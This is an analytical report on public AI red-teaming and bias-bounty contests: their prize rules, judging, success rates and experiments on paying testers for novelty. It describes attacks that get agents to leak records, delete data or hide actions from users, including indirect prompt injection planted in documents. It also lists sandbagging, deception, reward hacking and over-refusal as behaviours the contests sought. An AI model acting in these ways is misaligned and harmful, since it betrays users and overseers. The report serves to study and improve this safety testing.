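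Some of these tasks were much easier to judge than Twitter's. For the extremist images, the organisers could compare each model's answers with labels that entrants hadn't seen. But building a good image detector doesn't uncover a flaw in an existing system, so many bias bounties moved away from auditing as they adopted tasks with clear scores.

Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty* announces that the programme will move to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries, partly to cut costs by standardising how it scores submissions. Tech Africa's *GSMA and Zindi launch AI safety challenge to stress-test language models* (2026) reports that in March Zindi and the mobile industry's trade body also launched a contest closer to red-teaming, with an open call to find flaws in language models trained or used in Africa.

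Companies have reasons not to hold such contests themselves. Kucenko and colleagues write that companies may fear appearing to admit bias, that checking reports takes work, and that a finding could force a company to rebuild a model from scratch. Kayser-Bril adds that people harmed by a biased algorithm are often not the company's paying customers. The law may require a company to disclose a leak of customers' data, but in 2021 he saw no comparable pressure over bias.

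### Why one bad answer is not enough

Twitter announced its winners at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. The convention's AI Village later held two public contests for red-teaming language models. Humane Intelligence based its first bias bounty on data from the 2023 contest, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

A crowd that tests a chatbot will nearly always catch it misbehaving. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one question in 100. If 2,000 people each ask it ten questions, they should collect about 200 harmful answers. Those transcripts would look alarming even if the developer had openly stated the 1 per cent failure rate.

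In 2024 the AI Village had entrants test OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that used a second model, WildGuard, to enforce its safeguards. They received OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how well. One claim in it was that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Entrants were meant to find flaws that the card didn't mention and show that the model misbehaved more often than the card implied, not just report isolated failures.

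That takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the model really refuses only 90 per cent of toxic questions about left-handed people. In 20 attempts, an entrant would expect two failures, but a model that met the 95 per cent standard would also fail at least twice about 26 per cent of the time, so two failures are weak evidence. In 200 attempts, the entrant would expect 20 failures, and a model that met the standard would produce at least that many less than 1 per cent of the time.

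Even 200 attempts can mislead if the entrant chooses what to report. An entrant who tests 20 groups, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, should expect one false alarm even if the model treats every group equally well. A careful judge would therefore ask how many groups the entrant had tested, and might repeat the test with fresh questions.

### How a winner got from eight prompts to twenty

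The winner of the prize for best single submission described the process in a post for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The winner first got the model to output dangerous information. The adjudicators suggested improvements, the winner added some statistics, and the revised report earned a bounty.

On the second day the organisers added a higher tier for entrants who showed a substantial flaw and collected hundreds of samples as evidence. The winner found the distinction confusing at first and asked an organiser, who recommended some reading. The winner concluded that the real target was the model card and looked for a problem missing from its warnings.

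The card didn't cover whether the model was suitable for legal advice. The winner first tested whether the model would agree with common misunderstandings of the law. It often did, but someone had to read every answer closely to confirm this. The winner then asked about laws that didn't exist. Any summary of an imaginary law is false, so the winner no longer had to check each answer against real law. Choosing a test with obvious failures also makes the judges' work easier.

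The winner submitted eight such prompts with their success rates. An adjudicator replied that the report was close to qualifying for the higher tier but needed 20 different prompts. This was sensible because running eight prompts hundreds of times shows only that those eight are reliable, while 20 prompts about different imaginary laws are better evidence that the model has a general problem with legal questions. The winner wrote 12 more, and the report won.

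The feedback resembles the advice that Climate CoLab's judges gave to semi-finalists. It takes judges' time, but without it the winner might have stopped at eight, leaving the organisers with a less useful report or none. A contest that scores each entry only once, at the end, loses findings that need just another hour's work.

In response to the report, the developers added a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional. The warning doesn't change how the model behaves, so it only helps people who read the model card, and someone who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice probably won't.

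The winner also concluded from the contest that anyone testing a model's legal advice needs lawyers to help design the tests and assess the answers. The judges' own knowledge limited what the contest could find. They had trouble grading samples in foreign languages, so from the second day they accepted only English, which excluded flaws that appear only in other languages.

### OpenAI's search for unknown flaws

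In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for flaws in its new gpt-oss models, about 70 times as much as Twitter had offered. It ran the contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, describes the types of flaw it wanted, including:

- **Reward hacking:** getting a good score without doing the intended task.
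- **Deception:** hiding aims or misleading the user.
- **Sandbagging:** deliberately doing badly in a test, for example after recognising that it is a test.
- **Misuse of tools:** using other software in ways it shouldn't, such as to leak data.

All of these are harder to judge than a toxic answer, because most depend on why the model did something. A model that does badly on a test may be sandbagging or may be unable to do better. To tell the difference, an entrant would have to show that the same model can do the task under other conditions and rule out ordinary explanations for the better result, such as a clearer question.

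OpenAI also wanted flaws that nobody had identified before. This condition discourages entrants from submitting well-known tricks, but it is hard to meet. Entrants can search published research but cannot see what the company's own testers have found. Weedon objects that it was unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. An entrant could therefore spend weeks on a flaw that OpenAI had already found.

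Novelty is also a matter of degree. If somebody has reported that a model misleads users about its work on programming tasks, a judge must decide whether the same behaviour on accounting tasks is new. A strict judge would reject useful evidence that the problem is widespread, while a lenient one might pay for the same flaw many times. Organisers should be strict if they want to discover unknown kinds of flaw. If they want to know how common a flaw is, they should pay for repeated reports, as Twitter did to some extent.

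The models were "open-weight", meaning that anyone could download and modify them. OpenAI couldn't withdraw or repair copies that people already had, so a finding might arrive too late to protect their users, but it could still help with later models. OpenAI argued that each new flaw could become a reusable test.

Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, welcomed the contest but argued that its emphasis on novelty could draw attention away from known harms, such as models' poorer performance in some languages. She wanted OpenAI to report which findings it acted on and why, which the prizes alone would not show.

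### Helping ordinary users write useful reports

Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners of bias bounties had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even though people without coding experience could enter most of the contests. Humane Intelligence's lists of winners also suggest a small pool of people. Six of the named winners won in more than one set of challenges, and three of the six winners in the second set had already won in the first. The repeat winners may have been the best entrants, but repeat wins are also more likely when few people enter.

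In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to help people without such skills. They began by asking 11 people, aged 18 to 80, to look for harmful bias in Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Ten had never used this kind of program. After asking for a picture of an African man and his car, one participant suspected bias in which objects the program showed with which people. To test this, the participant asked for the same man and car in the United States, and then in Africa.

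Changing one detail at a time like this is the beginning of an audit. Every participant found it helpful to see two sets of pictures side by side. Participants also noticed more when they asked about places they had lived, or about their own jobs and hobbies. Nearly all of them asked about these things only after the researchers suggested it, so an organiser who wants people to use their personal knowledge probably has to ask them to.

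Deng and colleagues also interviewed seven people in industry who had involved users in testing AI products. They then built WeAudit, a website that lets users compare pictures, see what others have found, write structured reports, and discuss and check one another's findings. Over three weeks, 45 people used it to audit Stable Diffusion. Ten practitioners who reviewed the results found them insightful and said they could imagine using WeAudit in their own work.

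Those opinions are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a list of flaws the practitioners went on to fix. The study does show that people don't need to build a model or write code to produce reports that practitioners take seriously. A contest could use the same kind of form and leave the large-scale testing to its own staff. For example, a user might notice that a program draws disabled people as sad and lonely, and an engineer could then generate 1,000 pictures to see how often this happens.

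### Who takes part and who sets the questions

Better forms don't change who decides what the crowd should look for. This question of who decides is the main concern of Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that the organisers of most such events gather a group, give it access to a system, ask it to provoke bad behaviour, and use the results to improve and test models.

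The researchers object that the public comes in only after a company has built the system. Participants can report that a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but they have no say in whether anyone should build a chatbot for legal advice. The researchers also ask whether these events protect the public or merely use it for testing, since participants get little influence in return. They do see value in the events as public education, because people learn how AI systems fail.

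Twitter's contest illustrates the problem, because entrants examined an algorithm the company was already phasing out, while the software that chose which posts and advertisements people saw remained closed. Twitter did settle the larger question of whether a machine should crop photos at all, deciding that people should usually do it themselves, but it did so after unpaid complaints from users. The Algorithmic Justice League pointed out that the contest did not reward the people who first raised the alarm.

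Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop on queer people's experience of AI. Its organisers argued that bias bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. Participants worried that a company judging its own flaws has a conflict of interest, and that taking part in a bounty could expose people to hateful material or reveal their sexuality against their will.

Twitter's contest had no community ownership, yet entrants reported biases affecting veterans, religious groups, disabled people and Arabic speakers, groups the company's earlier research had not covered. "Cannot be effective" is therefore too strong a claim about finding flaws. The argument is more convincing about fixing them, because a company that runs the contest can also ignore the results.

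The organisers have answered some of these criticisms. Twitter wrote that successful entrants included people with no expertise in machine learning. Humane Intelligence says it designs challenges with the people most affected, and that the move to Zindi should bring in more people without advanced degrees. It has been planning to base a challenge about a farming chatbot on the knowledge and experience of women farmers in Africa and India. This would give outsiders a say in the questions, but only about a chatbot that already exists.

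Contests can also let entrants decide more of what to test. The winner at DEF CON in 2024 chose legal advice, which the organisers had not asked anyone to test, because the model card did not cover it. The winner then had to persuade the judges that the subject mattered. An organiser who publishes a list of wanted flaws gets reports that are easier to compare, but is less likely to hear about a problem that isn't on the list.

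## The 2025 AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge published a list of 44 things an AI agent shouldn't do and paid people for getting agents to do them. Entrants had to work from this list, so software could do most of the judging, and the contest could handle far more entries than DEF CON's human judges could.

The challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the website of Gray Swan, an American AI security company. Its sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest public red-teaming contest up to that time.

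### What counted as a success

An AI agent is a language model that can act by using other software, for example to send e-mails or look up records. The contest's agents used 22 different models and had only simulated tools, so a success harmed nobody. Entrants had to get an agent to break its rules in one of four ways:

- **Leaking private information:** for example, a medical clerk reveals another patient's records.
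- **Pursuing a forbidden aim:** a sales agent sells 1,250 vials of insulin at $350 each, although the legal limit is $35.
- **Producing forbidden content:** a hiring assistant gives an underqualified applicant at least 8 out of 10.
- **Taking a forbidden action:** a calendar assistant deletes all of its user's events for 2025.

In some tasks, entrants talked to the agent directly. In others, they could only plant text in something the agent would read, such as a CV. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

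A program checked what the agent had done, such as whether it had overwritten another user's record. If success depended on wording, three language models judged the conversation by majority vote. Some tasks used both methods. Entrants could appeal a limited number of times each day, first to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI. On 2 April, four days before the challenge ended, Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute had joined as a second judge.

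Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because entrants don't complain when the judges wrongly accept an attempt. Zou and colleagues reviewed some of the accepted successes and found several that met the criteria as written but not their purpose. In one task, entrants had to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. One entrant met the minimum length by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times.

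Entrants knew the models only by code names such as Polaris and Capella, and trying to identify one could get them disqualified. This prevented them from singling out a famous company's model and allowed companies to enter models they hadn't released. Gray Swan kept seven of the models' real names secret afterwards, at the companies' request.

### What the prizes paid for

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the organisers divided the $171,800.

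| Part | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total successes | $86,000 | Ranked prizes for the most successes, in each of the first three weeks and overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Three pools of $15,000, each split equally among all successes in its period |
| First on a model | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to complete all of a week's tasks on a given model |
| Excessive refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who reported the most harmless requests that agents had refused |
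| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

For the ranked prizes, each combination of task and model counted once per person. This rewarded breadth, because entrants who had finished with the easy models could move up only by attacking the difficult ones. But getting a model to leak a medical record earned no more than getting it to speak French, and an attack that worked on ten weak models earned ten times as much as one that worked only on the strongest. Microsoft's earlier contest, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 according to its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), gave more points for harder levels.

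The shared pools let people with no hope of a ranked prize earn something. If there were 3,000 successes in the first two weeks, each would be worth $5. A pool has a known cost, unlike a bounty, but every new success makes the others worth less. Pools also reward the number of successes, and the easiest way to get more is to attack weak models. Gray Swan paid entrants only once they had earned $100 in total, so someone with 15 successes at $5 each had to wait for a future contest.

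The $300 prizes rewarded speed, and each model had its own prize, which gave people a reason to attack them all. But someone who completed eight of a week's nine tasks got nothing. New tasks appeared at 1 pm Eastern time on Saturdays, which is the middle of the night in Japan.

Speed mattered in the ranked prizes too. According to Gray Swan (2025), the five leaders each had 924 successes, which equals 44 tasks on each of 21 models. They had probably completed every task that counted, so only speed decided who got $2,000 and who got $1,000.

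The refusal prizes were a sensible counterweight, since an agent that refuses everything never breaks a rule. But the scheme didn't pay participants for explaining a flaw, showing how often it occurs or finding one that wasn't on the list. At DEF CON that August, Gray Swan instead offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that judges found most interesting.

### Who succeeded, and against which models

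Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.5 per cent) succeeded. Every model failed every task at least once. The prizes cost less than $3 per success, but many successes were repeats, as the 968 combinations of task and model averaged 64 successes each. This repetition helps in comparing models but is less useful to a company looking for new flaws, unless people reached the same result in different ways.

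The top ten entrants, about one in 200, had at least 14 per cent of the successes and won 31 per cent of the money. Only 161 people won anything. Among the five who each had 924 successes, winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, so timing and the smaller prizes made a large difference.

Even the best entrants didn't earn much. According to Gray Swan, by October 2025 no one had won more than $10,870 in total across all the contests on the site. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who started for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. The ten leaders also got fast-tracked job interviews, which some of them may have valued more than the prizes.

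Bigger prizes coincided with more entrants. Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, offered $40,000 and attracted 631 people. The 2025 contest offered about four times as much and attracted about three times as many people, while Terwiesch and Xu's square-root rule predicts twice as many. But the two contests had different tasks and publicity, so this is weak evidence about the effect of money.

The table shows results for seven of the 22 models.

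| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Arcturus (unnamed) | 102,442 | 3,468 | 3.39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Zou and colleagues warn that the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because the model was added late, when entrants already had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that had worked on other models. More capable models weren't consistently more robust.

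### Why a success rate does not measure risk

An attack success rate depends on the attackers as well as the model. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable. An entrant needs 40 attempts to find a message that works on the first, then sends the same message to the second, where it works immediately. The success rate is 2.5 per cent against the first model and 100 per cent against the second.

The payment rules also affect the rate. Repeating a success didn't improve an entrant's rank, so people who had broken a weak model had a reason to move on. If the rules had paid for repeats, entrants could have kept sending the same working message, and the weak models' rates would have been much higher.

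Zou and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent, with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks and 27.1 per cent for indirect ones. But 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is a rate of about 3.4 per cent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants in a later contest on the same site could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Successes made up 3.2 per cent of attempts in that contest but 12.8 per cent of submissions, so Zou and colleagues' 12.7 per cent may also be a share of submissions.

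A contest with different rules can produce a very different success rate. Stormrae (2026), a company that invited people to attack a single agent, reports five successes in 64,526 attempts, a rate more than 400 times lower than in Gray Swan's contest. But its entrants made about four attempts each, compared with about 900 each in Gray Swan's, so most of them can't have learned much about the agent.

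In real use, the risk also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they can try and how much damage a successful attack does. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at the lowest rate in the table, and a 99.9 per cent chance at the highest. The choice of model therefore matters much more against someone who gets one attempt than against someone who gets hundreds.

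Dziemian and colleagues call the attack success rates in their contest an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single exchange, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off their extra filters. But the average success rate includes attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker could exceed it even without those advantages.

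### Reusing the attacks

Zou and colleagues turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. They filtered the attacks with a stricter automatic judge and kept up to five for each combination of task and model, 4,700 in all. They tested 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. The models failed 20 to 60 per cent of the tasks with one attack per task, and most failed nearly all of them with ten. These figures are far higher than the contest's because every attack had already worked at least once.

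The researchers spent only about $1,000 on running the models to test whether saved attacks that worked on one also worked on others. They planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to prevent misuse and stop developers from preparing only for known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks still go out of date quickly, and plan to replace them with regular contests.

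The sponsoring companies also received the attacks. Gray Swan told entrants in the contest's rules that it didn't train its own defences on the attacks. In 2026, however, Forbes reported that the company used data from its contests to train two commercial products, one of which blocks harmful requests and answers. The policy may have changed, or the training data may have come from other contests.

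### Later contests

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe used only indirect attacks. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to do what the attacker wanted and hide it from its user.

| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
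| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Success rates by model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

Each entrant saw different code names for the models, so entrants couldn't tell one another which model was weak. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. This makes the comparison between models more convincing. But the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, so the results still depend heavily on what they chose to try.

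Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5. Entrants broke it on only 13 of 37 tasks, whereas they had broken every model in the 2025 contest on every task. Some of this difference may reflect progress, but entrants made only about 12,000 attempts against it, roughly a ninth as many as against the most robust model of 2025. Successful attacks were also still accumulating at a steady rate, so more attempts would probably have broken it on more tasks.

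Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of successful attacks. But when the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, two others did worse, so a model's rank depends partly on the testing method.

Attacks that beat robust models were the most useful for testing others. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks saved from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. An organiser who wants attacks for a benchmark should therefore pay more for beating a robust model, rather than reward every success equally.

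*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such comparisons can help people choose a model. The comparisons have to be recent, though, because developers often replace their models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026) describes a test of four newer models that used the same number of attacks on each and reported the cost of finding an attack that worked.

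Organisers have continued to offer prizes for attacking agents. In March 2026, the British research agency ARIA began looking for a partner to build a permanent arena, open to anyone in the world. Its *Request for Proposal* (2026) promises a prize pool of several million pounds and sets out plans to test the security of agents that deal with one another. In August, CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a $100,000 contest.

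## Experiments on what red-teamers are paid for and told

In the 2025 agent contest, entrants got the same credit towards the ranked prizes for a familiar attack as for a new one. An organiser looking for new flaws could pay more for results unlike those it already has. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with this approach, in which participants paid for novelty did worse than those paid for harm alone.

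That paper is a working draft. A later version by the same three authors is a chapter of Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026). The figures here come from the dissertation, which withdraws one of the draft's claims.

### Measuring novelty

The researchers recruited 521 U.S. residents in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassment. An OpenAI program scored every reply for harm from 0 to 1.

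The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. The first group saw the harm score and earned a bonus proportional to the highest score in each chat. The second also saw a novelty score and earned a bonus based on the highest product of the two scores.

The novelty score came from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 1,536 of them, that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the cosine distance is

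1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The software measured how far each reply was from the closest earlier reply in the same group. For example, using lists of only two numbers, if the earlier replies are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the new one is (0.8, 0.6), the distances are 0.2 and 0.04. Only the 0.04 counts, so the new reply gets a low novelty score.

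The comparison left out replies from the current chat, so testers could refine an attack without making it look less novel. But once any tester had obtained a reply, similar replies earned less in every later chat, including that tester's own.

### Two ceilings on pay

In the first experiment, the bonus for people paid for novelty was multiplied by a novelty score between 0 and 1. They could earn no more than the others for the same reply, and might have tried less hard for that reason. In the second, the researchers rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2 when calculating pay, so the same reply earned at least as much as in the other group, and up to twice as much. If paying for novelty hurt results in both experiments, low pay could not be the whole explanation.

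Suppose a score of 1 earns £1 and there are five chats instead of three. Ros and Sam each find five failures, one per chat. Ros gets the same kind of insult every time, each with a harm score of 0.8. Her novelty score is 0.5 the first time and 0.1 after that. Sam finds five different kinds of failure, each with a harm score of 0.6 and a novelty score of 0.5.

| Payment rule | Ros (one kind) | Sam (five kinds) |
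|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 5 × 0.8 = £4.00 | 5 × 0.6 = £3.00 |
| Harm × novelty, first experiment | 0.8 × (0.5 + 4 × 0.1) = £0.72 | 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = £1.50 |
| Harm × novelty, second experiment | 0.8 × (1.5 + 4 × 1.1) = £4.72 | 5 × 0.6 × 1.5 = £4.50 |

Sam earns about twice as much as Ros under the first novelty rule, but Ros earns slightly more under the second because the rescaling guarantees payment for repeating a known failure. The second experiment therefore changed both the total pay and the balance between harm and novelty.

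### Less harm and no more novelty

The table shows average scores for the best reply in each chat, meaning the one with the highest harm × novelty. Novelty is on its original 0 to 1 scale in both experiments.

| | First: paid for harm | First: paid for both | Second: paid for harm | Second: paid for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 248 | 273 | 287 | 267 |
| Harm | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
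| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harm × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Paying red-teamers for novelty barely changed novelty, but it lowered the harm score by 28 per cent in the first experiment and 22 per cent in the second. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance.

The evidence is weaker for the combined score, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure. Walter describes its fall as statistically significant in both experiments, but the two-sided p-values are 0.050 and 0.074. The smaller, one-sided p-values come from testing for a fall, although the researchers had predicted a rise. Still, the experiments used different people and produced very similar results. Combining them by a standard method gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the fall is probably real.

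Low pay may have contributed to the lower harm among people paid for novelty in the first experiment. At a typical novelty score of 0.37, they earned only 37 per cent as much as the other group for the same increase in harm, and they sent 8.5 messages per chat, compared with 9.3. In the second experiment, people paid for novelty earned over a third more than the other group for the same increase in harm, and the two groups sent almost the same number of messages, but harm was still lower in the group paid for novelty.

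The researchers think pursuing two aims at once was too demanding, which would fit the results, but they didn't measure mental effort. The groups also differed in more than pay, because only one read instructions about novelty and saw a novelty score after every reply. To separate these effects, an organiser could show a third group the novelty score but pay it only for harm.

### The disappearing gain in efficiency

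The 2025 draft reported that paying for novelty was more efficient in the first experiment because it produced more novelty-weighted harm (harm × novelty) per unit of bonus. Walter attributes this to the payment rule. The group paid for novelty earned bonuses proportional to that same measure, so each unit of bonus always bought one unit of it, however badly people did. In the group paid for harm alone, a chat that scored 0.092 on the measure cost at least 0.222 in bonus, so each unit of bonus bought at most about 0.4 units.

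In the second experiment, the group paid for novelty was less efficient. The comparison also covers only bonuses, not the fixed payment everyone received. An organiser who gets less from each person for the same fixed payment may not save anything.

### When novelty pay might help

Novel replies don't help people find flaws if they are harmless. Among replies above a minimum harm score, novelty was higher in the group paid for novelty in nearly every comparison. With a minimum of 0.5, for example, it was 0.425 compared with 0.406 in the first experiment, and 0.419 compared with 0.403 in the second.

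Walter recommends setting such a minimum before paying for novelty. That seems sensible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody was paid under that rule. Paying for novelty also affected which replies cleared the minimum, so those that cleared it with and without novelty pay may have come from different kinds of people. If novelty pay distracted weaker testers most, those who still succeeded would be unusually good. Many beginners might also have earned no bonus under a rule with a minimum.

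The embedding score may also be a poor guide to what organisers want. It rates an insult about sport as novel if earlier ones were about politics, even if both expose the same weakness in the model. Average novelty was between 0.33 and 0.43 for every common strategy in the first experiment, so the score gave people little reason to change their methods. They also couldn't tell from the score which areas nobody had explored.

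People often used hateful language or insults, apparently expecting the model to reply in kind. Role-play and requests for more examples or nastier versions got much more harmful replies on average. Walter concludes that testers need training in better methods. But people usually ask for something nastier only after the model has produced something nasty, so that method may have worked partly because of when they used it.

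The dissertation also concludes that selecting skilled testers matters more than the design of the payment, because the better-paid half of participants produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harm. But pay depended on performance, so the better-paid half was bound to do better. To show that an organiser could identify skilled testers in advance, the researchers would have needed to measure skill beforehand.

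### Instructions in past exercises

The organiser also decides what to tell testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated. They identified thirteen ways in which the instructions and their settings varied:

- The target ranged from any bad behaviour at all to a single named risk with its own subcategories.
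- Some instructions were one sentence long, and others ran to more than 500 words.
- Some gave complete examples of attacks, while others left everything to the tester.
- Some defined harm category by category, while others never said what would count.
- People had between thirty minutes and two weeks.
- Organisers offered fixed payments, prize money or simply a chance to contribute to AI safety.

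Instructions for people usually began with the aim and often listed what they mustn't do. Instructions for AI attackers usually assigned the model a role, such as expert red-teamer, and often told it to ignore ethical limits.

The review shows that two exercises may give testers almost entirely different instructions even when they test the same system for the same harm. It doesn't show which instructions work better, because the exercises also differed in their testers, models and rewards. Some organisers published no instructions, which makes their success rates hard to interpret.

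### Simulated testers with different instructions

To compare instructions directly, Feffer and colleagues ran simulations with a language model as the attacker. They took five real sets of instructions written for people, including those for the 2025 agent contest, and had a model rewrite each set for three types of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest versions mentioned only physical harm, the next mentioned loss of life, and the most specific were about making a particular poison.

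An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each version, and the researchers used the same automatic method to refine them all. They tried the prompts on five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
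| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More specific instructions reduced success for two of the three types of harm. But they also change the task, because an attacker told to find any physical harm can choose an easy one, while one told to ask about a poison may face the model's strongest safeguards. An organiser worried about the poison would learn little from a higher success rate on easier harms.

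Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the type of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change in the model under attack multiplies them by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. They conclude that organisers should publish an exercise's instructions, because the instructions help determine which flaws it finds. That is good advice, although neither estimate can be precise with only three types of harm and five models.

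The researchers assigned the type of harm and the level of detail, but not the other features they compared. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included a definition of harm (15.1 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent without one), and less often with medium-length instructions than with short or long ones.

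The results for examples and definitions come from comparing only five original documents, which also differed in many other ways. Even if every document with examples had outperformed every document without them, chance alone would produce that result at least one time in ten. The thousands of attacks make each document's success rate more precise, but the sample is still five documents.

The main patterns also appeared with a more advanced model as the attacker or as the target. But the simulations involved no people, and people may respond differently. For instance, Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may trigger refusals. If the attacking model is the one refusing, the same definition might still help a person who wasn't sure what to look for. Suggestions about what to look for seemed to help participants in the WeAudit study.

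### Exploring or classifying

People may also understand the same instructions differently. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of prompts for red-teaming. The practitioners' professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw the work as exploration or classification.

This difference matters for pay. If an organiser asks for "diverse failures" and offers a bonus for each one, an explorer might spend a day following one strange answer through a long conversation, while a classifier might write one prompt for each harm on a known list. The classifier would probably earn more, even if the organiser had hoped for the strange answer. Showing red-teamers an example of a finding that would earn the bonus might help more than a longer definition of diversity.

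Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that risks can arise over several turns of conversation, or in exchanges across languages and cultures. A payment rule that scores one reply at a time, like the one in the novelty experiments, can miss harm that builds gradually. But the interviews covered how practitioners create and evaluate their collections and what tools they need, so the findings cannot show how people with different backgrounds respond to different payments.

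### Experts, larger sums and recruiters

The novelty experiments tested ordinary Prolific users on one weak model and one kind of harm. Participants typically spent a little over half an hour on the task. Average hourly pay was £6.41 in the first experiment and £9.79 in the second, or roughly £4 and £6 per person.

Experts with several weeks to work might respond differently to being paid for novelty. Participants in these experiments sent about 27 messages each, too few for most people to run out of familiar ideas. Someone who has already tried all the usual attacks may be better able to pursue new ones, and may need a reason to keep looking.

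When red-teamers are paid for novelty, large prizes might attract people who can manage both aims, but they would also give people more reason to exploit the score, for example by getting the model to repeat the same insult about one subject after another. None of these experiments varied the prize size while keeping the rest of the payment rule the same.

These studies didn't test referral rewards either. Everyone in the novelty experiments came through Prolific, and nobody could earn money by recruiting a better tester. The simulations didn't involve human testers.

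## Whether referral rewards would work for AI auditing and red-teaming

No AI contest or bounty appears to have paid people for flaws that their recruits found. The 2025 agent contest came closest, with an advertised draw for five Apple laptops in which people who invited friends had better chances. But the draw gave nobody a share of what their friends won, and Gray Swan's breakdown of the $171,800 in prizes includes no referral payment.

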